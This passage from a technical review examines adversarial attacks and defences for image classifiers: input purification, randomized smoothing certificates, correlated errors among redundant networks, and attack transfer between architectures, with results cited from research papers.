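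Diffusion purification is a more elaborate way to clean an image. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The defence first adds random noise to the input to mask the perturbation. The model then removes the noise in many small steps until a natural-looking picture remains, and a classifier labels the result. Each run gives a slightly different picture, so the system can also take a vote over the labels from several runs. Even with such a vote, the defence's robustness collapsed in the re-evaluation by Kassis and colleagues described earlier.

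### One perturbation for all the copies

These attacks work because every copy comes from the same altered image by a known rule. If t₁ to tₖ are the transformations, the attacker looks for a single perturbation δ that maximises the total loss over all copies:

max Σ L(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y), over all δ within the budget

Each transformation becomes one more layer in the calculation.

Averaging over copies can still make the attacker's task harder, and the earlier linear example shows by how much. An aligned perturbation of 8/255 could shift that classifier's score by 4.8. If the system averages the scores of 30 copies, the result is still a weighted sum of the original pixel values. The largest possible shift would remain 4.8 if every copy used the same weights, but if the signs of the weights at each pixel were unrelated from copy to copy, the weights would mostly cancel and the largest shift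 would be about 0.7.

Real copies lie between these extremes. The network has to recognise the cat in every crop, so it responds to many of the same features each time, and the attacker can target those. Making the copies more different reduces this overlap but also removes information the network needs. A 90 × 90 crop, for instance, contains only 16% of the original picture.

Adding adversarial training to such a defence doesn't reliably help. Xu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network kept 94% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.4 with a one-bit filter and 15% without it, but their attacker didn't know about the filter. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone. The network learns little from adversarial training if the transformation prevents the training attack from finding adversarial examples.

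### Different transformations, same effect

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) compared many of these methods under the same conditions and reported five main findings. First, all defences that disturb the input work about equally well, whether they compress the image, reduce its colours or add random noise. Their effectiveness depends on how much they change the image. At the best setting, each restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet against an attacker who didn't know about the defence.

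Their explanation for this recovery is another of the five findings. Adversarial examples close to the original image are unstable. The paper approximates the network's confidence f after a small disturbance e:

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e · ∇f(x) + ½ eᵀHe

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. The slopes and the curvature tended to be larger around adversarial images than around natural ones, so the same amount of noise changes the prediction more. An attack that minimises its perturbation stops just across the decision boundary, and a modest disturbance often pushes the image back. Any disturbance of the right size works, so JPEG compression has no special advantage over plain noise. An attacker can counter this defence by moving the image farther past the boundary, as Sharma and Chen did.

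Attacks also transfer between these defences. Dziedzic and Krishnan computed perturbations against a network protected by random Laplace noise and tried them on networks with other defences. The attacker took only one adaptive step. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | No attack | Attack designed for Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based compression | 93.32% | 3.05% |
| Colour-depth reduction | 93.01% | 23.35% |
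| Compression by matrix factorisation (SVD) | 93.12% | 24.60% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.53% | 23.80% |
| Uniform noise | 91.60% | 39.15% |
| Laplace noise | 91.35% | 46.70% |

The paper's text gives a maximum of about 23.8% for the randomised defences, which doesn't match the last two rows. Whichever figure is right, keeping the choice of transformation secret offers little protection, because an attack prepared for the strongest kind of noise also works against most of the others. With an unlimited number of adaptive steps, the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

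Defences added only at test time offered almost no robustness to adaptive attacks. The best results came from adding noise before every convolutional layer, during both training and use, but this noise was partly hiding the gradient. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws lowered accuracy by about ten points more than ordinary PGD did, and a black-box attack that follows the decision boundary failed because the boundary kept moving. The measured robustness is therefore an upper bound that a better attack might lower. Randomized smoothing, which also trains on noisy images, avoids this uncertainty because it comes with a proof of how large a perturbation the vote can withstand.

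### Compression before and after an attack

A compressed copy can help or hurt the defence, depending on when the attacker acts. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who alters the image after compression, for example by intercepting it between the camera that compresses it and the computer that classifies it.

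They tested both orders on CIFAR-100 with a network that had 79.26% clean accuracy. Applying FGSM after JPEG compression reduced accuracy to 8.46%. Applying FGSM first reduced it to 23.38%, and compression then raised it to 45.86%. They attribute the difference to the detail lost in compression. They took 100 correctly classified images and examined many nearby points in a plane around each. As compression became stronger, the network labelled a smaller share of those points correctly, and the correct class led by less on average. Compressed images therefore tend to start closer to a decision boundary, so a smaller perturbation can change their label.

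The size of the amplification is uncertain. The paper gives two different accuracies for ordinary FGSM on this network, 23.4% and 10.03%. It also states that the budgets were the same, but lists larger default budgets for some attacks on compressed images. In its comparison across four budgets, attacking after compression always did more damage, but the gap for FGSM shrank from 3.9 percentage points at the smallest budget to 0.7 at the largest. Part of the gap may come from compression itself, which causes some errors without any attack. The budget doesn't count the changes compression makes to the image, because the paper measures the perturbation from the compressed image.

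The finding is compatible with the earlier defences, which compress the image after the attack, but it affects the design of a redundant system. If compressed copies lie closer to the decision boundary, the network will more often classify them differently from the original even when the image is clean, causing more false alarms. If all the copies come from a file that someone altered after compression, the check starts from an image that was already easier to attack.

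### Natural errors and unaware attackers

Comparing copies takes little computation and works with an existing network. It is most useful when the disturbance was not designed to survive the transformation. A median filter removes isolated wrong pixels, whether from a faulty sensor or an attack that changes only a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a filter with a 2 × 2 window raised accuracy under four such attacks from 0% to between 76% and 88%. Filtering every image also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%, which is a reason to use the filtered copy for comparison and take the label from the original.

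If copies of a natural image get different labels, the image may also lie close to a decision boundary, making its label unreliable. Doran and Reif's rotated 8s are consistent with this, although there are too few of them to show how many natural errors a system would catch. Comparing copies cannot reveal errors whose cause affects every copy equally. If glare hides a pedestrian in the original picture, it hides the pedestrian in every crop, and their labels will agree.

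False alarms limit the use of such a check in a vehicle. Xu and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 4.93% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a system classifying ten images a second would reject a clean one about every two seconds, which is too often to brake each time. An online service can tolerate more alarms and look for patterns in them. The CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22% of attack images that had failed to fool the network, more than four times its rate on clean images. A user who sends thousands of slightly altered pictures to find one that works might therefore be noticed before succeeding, if the operator counts each user's alarms.

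## Voting over noisy copies with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a form of data redundancy that comes with a proof. The system adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, the proof gives a certified radius within which no perturbation can change the outcome. Lécuyer and colleagues used the idea to train the first ImageNet classifier with such a guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved how large a radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

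### Counting the votes

The method needs a base classifier f, which can be any network, and a noise level σ. For each copy, the program adds a separate random number to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f gives to such copies most often. Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

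1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label, for example "cat".
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get "cat".
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on pA, the true probability of "cat". The method allows at most a 0.1% chance that this bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, output "cat" and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Using more copies allows a stronger guarantee. If 90% of the copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound on the probability of "cat" under noise is about 0.897 with 100,000 copies, but only about 0.78 with 100.

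The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so it is usually trained on images with the same noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that standard smoothing correctly classified and certified 41.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.5 when the network was trained on noisy images, and 0.8% when it was not.

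### The certified radius

If pB is the probability of the second most likely label, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64 in the L2 norm.

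In practice, Cohen and colleagues replace pA with its lower bound and assume that all remaining votes go to one other label. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this shorter version certifies nothing when pA is below 0.5, even though the full formula may still give a positive radius. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.20, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

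The proof uses the worst base classifier that would produce the observed vote. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image "cat", and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies around the image shifts by δ too. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most "cat" votes after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It assigns other labels exactly where the shift increases the density of copies by the largest factor.

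For this worst classifier, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or 0.64, from the original image. After a shift of 0.3, the share of "cat" votes is Φ(1.28 − 0.3/0.5), or about 75%. The share falls to 50% at a shift of 0.64, so any smaller shift leaves "cat" in the majority. Every other classifier with the same original vote keeps at least as many "cat" votes after the same shift.

The proof makes no assumptions about how f works, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with at least a given certified radius, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius, apart from the small sampling error.

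Noise and voting offer much less protection without a proof. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of one network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% under AutoAttack to 11% under an adaptive attack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

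### Small changes to every pixel

An L2 radius of 0.64 allows a single pixel value to change by 163 brightness steps, but allows a much smaller change per value if every value changes. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by an amount a gives an L2 size of a × √150,528, or about 388a. The largest a within the radius is therefore 0.64/388, or about 0.4 of a brightness step. An attacker who changes values by one full step can alter about 26,600 of them, or 18%, before leaving the certified region.

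The usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 size of 12.2 on such an image. Certifying that with 90% of the vote would require a σ of about 9.5, more than nine times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise the picture through that much noise.

Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of noise distributions, the certifiable L∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that any noise that gives an L∞ guarantee for every base classifier must grow in proportion to √d for almost all pixels. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives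 a similar limit for every method that uses only the probability of a correct vote. These results limit only what a vote count can prove, so a particular network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

Higher resolution can make up for some of the loss. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of the same picture remains recognisable under heavier noise. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so doubling the width and height allows σ to double. The L2 radius and √d then both double, so the guarantee per pixel value stays the same.

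### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures from 2025 and 2026. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports lower figures from a larger test.

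| Method | Test images | Copies per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

With only 100 test images, the 74% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so part of the lead over Lei and colleagues may be due to chance.

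Hedayatnia and colleagues use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The proof treats the diffusion model and the classifier together as f, so this system, unlike diffusion purification, has a guarantee that does not depend on whether anyone has found a good attack.

The figures in each row can come from different noise levels. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' best system for a radius of 0.5 correctly classified 67% of clean images, while their best for a radius of 3.0 correctly classified 44% and certified 12%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. The proof still holds if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified region.

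### Thirty frames a second

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 images, with 100,000 copies of each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and 100,000 copies of every frame would require three million network runs a second. One of Lei and colleagues' networks certified an image in six seconds with 10,000 copies, but the camera would record 180 frames in that time.

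A vehicle could use far fewer copies if it took the vote without computing a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image, or four to five frames. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain more often by using a perturbation smaller than the certified radius to push the vote close to a tie, without changing the underlying majority.

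Researchers have tried to replace most of the network runs with an estimate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. But Lin and colleagues draw their samples from a formula that approximates the network's outputs under noise, so the confidence bound applies to that formula rather than to the real vote. For networks trained without noise, they report 81.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, where real votes certified 0.8%. The approximation evidently does not match the real vote, so the higher figure is not a guarantee in Cohen and colleagues' sense.

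*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote. Its predicted radius was too large for about a fifth of the test images, by roughly 30% on average. *RRISE* also uses a predictor, but corrects it with a separate set of calibration images so that the radii are valid with high probability. Such corrections normally assume that new images resemble the calibration images, and an attacker can choose images that don't.

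### Smoothing an ensemble

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used an ensemble as the base classifier. Each noisy copy goes through k networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The system averages their logits and counts the result as one vote.

Noise makes the lead of "cat" over the next label vary from copy to copy, and a copy votes for another label when that lead falls below zero. Averaging k networks keeps the mean lead the same but reduces its variance to

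(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

of the variance for a single network. Here ζ is the correlation between the networks' responses to the same noise. If the responses are uncorrelated, ten networks reduce the variance to 10%. With a correlation of 0.8, they reduce it only to 82%, and even an unlimited number of networks could not bring it below 80%.

If there are two labels and the lead follows a bell curve, the certified radius equals σ times the mean lead divided by its standard deviation. Ten uncorrelated networks would then raise the radius in the earlier example from 0.64 to about 2.0, while ten networks with a correlation of 0.8 would raise it only to 0.71.

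The measured gains were closer to the second case. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of three to ten networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their strongest member's. That average can be misleading. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that training methods that raised the average made networks less robust on difficult images.

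Comparisons at a fixed radius are less favourable to the ensemble. In the ImageNet figures collected by Lei and colleagues, it reached 57.0% at a radius of 0.5, the same as the best of five methods that train a single network for smoothing. At 1.0 it reached 44.6%, against 44.0% for the best of the five. The ensemble took four minutes per image instead of 80 seconds. Horváth and colleagues reduced the computing time in two ways. When a user needs only a preset radius, the program draws copies in stages and stops once it has enough evidence, which cut the average time by a factor of up to 55. It also runs the full ensemble only if the first few networks disagree.

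The certificate holds even when the ensemble members' errors are correlated, because the proof treats the whole ensemble as one base classifier and does not require its members to fail independently. A shared weakness lowers the vote share, which shrinks the certified radius.

### What a certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one image, one norm and one radius. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, each had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A system that issued 30 certificates a second at that error rate could issue a false one about every 33 seconds. Cohen and colleagues found that requiring higher confidence has little effect on certified accuracy, so a designer could choose a much lower error rate.

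In use, the system receives an image that may already have been attacked. If it certifies a radius of 0.64 around that image, and the attacker changed the original by less than 0.64, the original would have received the same label. That label can still be wrong, because a natural source of error such as glare affects every noisy copy.

Many harmless changes also exceed the radius. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 image by one step changes it by about 1.5 in L2 distance. A sticker or a small rotation can cause a far larger change, and the certificate covers none of these changes.

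### Certificates without voting

Exact verification analyses the network itself and has no sampling error. A solver can search all the linear pieces of a ReLU network for a permitted perturbation that changes the label, including under an L∞ budget, and either find one or prove that none exists. However, each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and that networks of this size needed special training that limited what they could learn. Research on verification tools continues. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

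Another approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change. If a change of size s to the image never moves the list of logits by more than L × s, measured in L2, the correct class's lead divided by L√2 is a certified radius. With logits of 4, 2 and 1 and L = 1, the radius is (4 − 2)/√2, or about 1.41. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), such a certificate needs only one run of the network, but multiplying the limits of the separate layers usually makes L much too large. Designers therefore build networks whose layers keep L small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. For a camera, one run per frame is a large practical advantage over a vote of 100,000.

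## Why several networks make the same mistakes

Model redundancy helps less when the networks often fail on the same images. They already share many of their errors on unaltered images, and an attacker can make this overlap much larger.

### Multiplying failure probabilities

Suppose two networks each misclassify 1% of images. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of images, or 0.01%. Otherwise, the result also depends on the correlation ρ between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail together. For two networks with the same error rate p, the probability that both fail is

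p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.6, the probability that both networks fail is 0.01% + 0.594% = 0.604%, about 60 times what it would be if their failures were independent. When one of these networks fails, the other also fails about 60% of the time.

Even when each network becomes more accurate, they can still fail together far more often than independence predicts. If each network's error rate p falls from 1% to 0.1% and the correlation ρ between their errors stays at 0.6, both networks fail on about 0.06% of images. Independence would predict 0.0001%, so the actual rate is about 600 times the prediction, up from about 60 times before.

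Failures can be correlated simply because some images are harder than others. Suppose one image in 60 is hard, perhaps because it is dark or blurred, and two networks each fail independently on a random 60% of the hard images and never on the rest. Each network then has an error rate of 1%, but they fail together on 0.6% of all images, a correlation of about 0.6.

Conventional software has the same problem. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites earlier work showing that diversity among separately designed programs brought significant gains, but usually far smaller ones than if the programs had failed independently. It adds that designers need to know whether the failures are identical, because comparing the programs' outputs can only detect failures that make those outputs differ.

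### The data needed to prove safety

Correlated errors matter most when a manufacturer wants to use redundancy to reduce testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera frames a manufacturer would need to prove directly that a car's perception is safe enough. Their most favourable case uses one frame every ten metres, requires the car to be ten times safer than a human driver, and allows perception errors to cause half of the remaining fatal accidents. It requires 1.5 trillion frames without a fatal failure. Labelling them at the German minimum wage would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The least favourable case requires 23,000 trillion frames.

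Testing the whole system directly would take 1.5 trillion frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52.2 million, and three would reduce it to 1.54 million. But with a correlation of only 0.01, two subsystems would need 36.9 billion. By the same formulas, a correlation of 0.6 would raise the total to about 2.2 trillion, more than direct testing, because the manufacturer has to test each subsystem on its own data and to a stricter confidence level.

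The manufacturer would also have to prove that the correlation is low. Suppose the system is allowed to fail once in a million frames, so each of two subsystems can fail once in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then small enough only if ρ is about 0.001 or less. The uncertainty in a measured correlation is roughly 1/√N for N frames, so confirming such a low value takes a few million frames, while testing the whole system directly would take about three million. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving independence needs essentially as much data as the test it was meant to replace.

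### Correlations between trained networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small convolutional networks, using CIFAR-10 and the handwritten letters in EMNIST, an extension of MNIST. To make the two networks more different, they trained them on separate halves of the data, added a layer to one, or drew the starting weights from different distributions.

| What differed between the networks | Correlation on EMNIST | Correlation on CIFAR-10 |
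|---|---|---|
| Only chance differences in training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Design and distribution of starting weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only changing the training images made a clear difference. The most diverse CIFAR-10 pair had an average error rate of about 34%, so if their errors were independent, both networks would have failed on 11% of images. With a correlation of 0.65, the formula gives 26%. These networks were far less accurate than current ones, so the exact correlations may not apply to modern systems.

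Hard images explain part of the overlap. To test this, the researchers sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most diverse pairs, the correlation was only 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10 in the most uncertain group, but 1.00 and 0.99 in the most confident group. Confident errors are probably rare, and some may come from wrong labels in the dataset. Still, this is a problem for systems that compare answers, because a second network helped least when the first was confidently wrong.

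The researchers also tried to remove the overlap in errors through training. Whenever one network chose a wrong label, they added a penalty to the loss that grew with the probability the other network gave that label. On EMNIST, a moderate penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the two networks fell from over 91% to about 72%. Low correlation is easy to achieve if one network guesses at random, because its errors are then unrelated to the other network's, but such a network is useless as a check. Later methods for training diverse ensembles face the same risk.

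For 96% of the letters, at least one of five ordinarily trained EMNIST networks was right, and all five were wrong on the other 4% or so. Each network was wrong on about 9% of the letters, so if their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on fewer than one letter in 100,000. A system using the five networks could reach 96% accuracy only if it could pick a correct network whenever there was one.

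Giving each network a different view worked better. The researchers turned three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and trained one network on each. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.24. The networks were 70% to 82% accurate individually and 89% accurate when combined. Penalising shared errors did not help further. Even with a correlation of 0.24, two networks with 1% error rates would fail together about 25 times as often as independent ones. The views also came from one digital model, so the result is only weak evidence about physically different sensors such as cameras and radar.

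### Two networks that must agree

Doran and Reif tested a safety rule on MNIST that accepts a label only if two networks agree on it. Both networks were convolutional and had trained on the same images. One was the one-bit network from their rotation test, and it misclassified 0.42% of the 10,000 test digits. The other stored its weights and internal values with two bits each and misclassified 0.39%.

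Both networks were right on 9,946 digits. They agreed on a wrong label for 24 digits (0.24%) and disagreed on 30 (0.30%). Their separate accuracies imply that exactly one network was right on 27 of those 30, and that both were wrong, with different labels, on the other three. Both networks were therefore wrong on 27 digits in total, the 24 with the same wrong label and these three. If their errors were independent, their error rates of 0.42% and 0.39% would make both wrong on only 0.0016% of the digits, which is less than one digit in the test set. The correlation between their errors is about 0.67, close to the values for much less accurate networks in the previous experiments.

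The rule still reduced the number of accepted wrong labels to 24, from 39 for the better network alone, but it left 30 digits without a label. Safety engineers who assumed the networks' errors were independent would have expected the system to accept almost no wrong labels.

Using a very different network changed the results less than one might hope. A fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, misclassified 1.60% of the digits, including 25 of the 42 that the one-bit convolutional network got wrong. When paired, the two networks agreed on a wrong label for 19 digits, and the number of undecided cases rose to 158.

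Doran and Reif also added up the scores of two networks instead of comparing their labels. The best pair was right on 99.66% of the digits, slightly better than either network alone, but the rest of the system received all 34 remaining errors as ordinary labels. In another test, they trained two one-bit networks on separate halves of the data and added their scores. This pair was right on 99.57% of the digits, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the data. Combining the networks roughly made up for the smaller training sets.

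### Identical networks in lockstep

Safety-critical computers often run the same program on two processors and compare the results. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues describe two versions of this technique, called lockstep execution, in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*. In tightly coupled lockstep, both processors carry out each instruction within about two clock edges of each other, and a checker compares the data and instructions they exchange with memory. In loosely coupled lockstep, each processor runs at its own pace and the checker compares only the results, so it has to know when both have finished.

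Timing is a practical problem for neural networks. Doran and colleagues ran an object detector 100 times on each of 500 images, using two graphics boards of the same model. The boards had different timing patterns and occasional long delays, probably because of the operating system. A loosely coupled system would therefore need extra synchronisation. They consider programmable chips more suitable for tight coupling, because a designer can place two isolated copies of the network on one chip and send them input at the same moment.

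Lockstep detects faults that affect one copy, such as radiation flipping a bit in memory, but it cannot detect an adversarial perturbation. When Doran and Reif gave a network the same image 10,000 times, it produced exactly the same output each time. Two identical copies will therefore calculate the same wrong label from the same altered image, and the checker will detect no difference. For errors caused by the input, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to p, the error rate of a single network.

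Some designs use a second network that needs less computation, instead of a copy of the first. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) suggests that a small processor with lower numerical precision could check for large deviations in the output of a big one. This adds some diversity, but the one-bit and two-bit MNIST networks also differed in precision and still shared most of their errors.

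### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers measure transfer by computing perturbations for many images on one network, the source, and counting how many of the altered images another network, the target, mislabels. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested all 306 source-target pairs among 18 ImageNet networks. Transfer was sometimes one-sided. Perturbations from VGG-16, an older convolutional network, often fooled Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 rarely fooled VGG networks. A designer who tests only one direction may therefore wrongly conclude that two networks have different weaknesses.

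The measured transfer rate also depends on what a study counts. This study included images on which the attack failed even against the source network, which lowers the rate. Other studies count every wrong label from the target network, including mistakes it would have made without an attack, which raises the rate.

A weaker attack on the source network can transfer better to other networks than a stronger one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared attacks on networks that included two copies of Inception v3, trained separately from different random starts. An iterative attack fooled its source more than 99% of the time. FGSM was the least successful against the source but tended to transfer better. An iterative attack's many small steps can fit the perturbation to details that only the source network has.

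### Non-robust features

An attack built for one network can also fool another with a different design and different training images, even though their weaknesses could have been unrelated. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weaknesses come from the data. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Two networks trained on similar images will find many of the same patterns.

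Here, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has lowered y · f(x) as far as the perturbation budget allows. A visible tail might be a robust feature of dogs, while a faint texture might be useful but non-robust, because a small perturbation could replace it with the texture typical of cats.

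Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

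Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. The network still got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It must have learned something true about cats from pictures of dogs and other objects, and the perturbations were the main difference between the pictures labelled "cat" and the rest.

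A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. The new class depended on the old one, so all dogs, for example, were relabelled as cats. A network that learned to recognise the visible dogs would wrongly call dogs cats in the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He estimated that they could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random classes. This weakens the evidence from that version but leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection is less of a problem for the second version, where the robust features in the original pictures pointed to the wrong answer.

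To link the features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second kind of dataset, with perturbations from a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this dataset. Five designs is a small sample, but shared features would produce this pattern. They do not claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and they cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images.

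*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, so they are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In its experiments, perturbations that exploited this entanglement transferred to other networks, making them predict a chosen wrong label.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the adversarial examples around an image span about 25 dimensions, and that two networks share a significant fraction of those dimensions. An attacker therefore has many directions to choose from and needs only one that works on both networks. The paper also constructs cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer, so transfer is common but not inevitable.

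If this explanation is right, it also explains why diversity had limited benefit in the earlier experiments. Separate sets of training images from the same source contain the same non-robust features, and networks with different designs can still learn them.

### Transfer between current architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. In most tests they computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet-style images on a ResNet-50, then tested the altered images on three other convolutional networks and four transformers. The L∞ budget was 16/255, which is common in transfer studies but twice the 8/255 used in the earlier examples. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

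| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 32.8–54.6% | 11.9–19.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 17.7–36.5% | 7.5–15.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 37.4–57.9% | 14.5–28.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.6–98.8% | 90.6–97.1% |

With momentum, each step of an attack follows a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out directions that help only briefly. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines gradients from many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of the calculation. A perturbation that works on all of them cannot depend much on the details of one network.

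Under the simpler attacks, a transformer looks like a good partner for a convolutional network because most perturbations don't transfer between the two. OPS almost eliminates this advantage. A designer who tested the pair only with the momentum attack would greatly overestimate how independent the two networks are. The gap might be wider at 8/255, though. Wang and colleagues also point out that many of the newer attacks need much more computation.

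An adversarially trained network was harder to fool. OPS had a 60.9% success rate against it, and most other attacks had rates between 40% and 50%. Since the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, many of these successes were probably mistakes the network would have made without an attack.

### Attacking all the networks at once

Transfer tests still underestimate what an attacker who knows every network in the system can do. The earlier linear example, with 3,072 weights of +0.05 or −0.05, illustrates this. Suppose two such classifiers have weights with unrelated signs, and each gives the correct label a lead of 2. A perturbation of 8/255 aligned with the first classifier shifts its score by 4.8 but hardly changes the second's, because the effects on the second mostly cancel, so the perturbation does not transfer. But the two classifiers' weights have the same sign at about half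 of the pixel values. If the attacker changes only those values, both scores shift by about 2.4, which is more than the lead of 2, and both classifiers fail.

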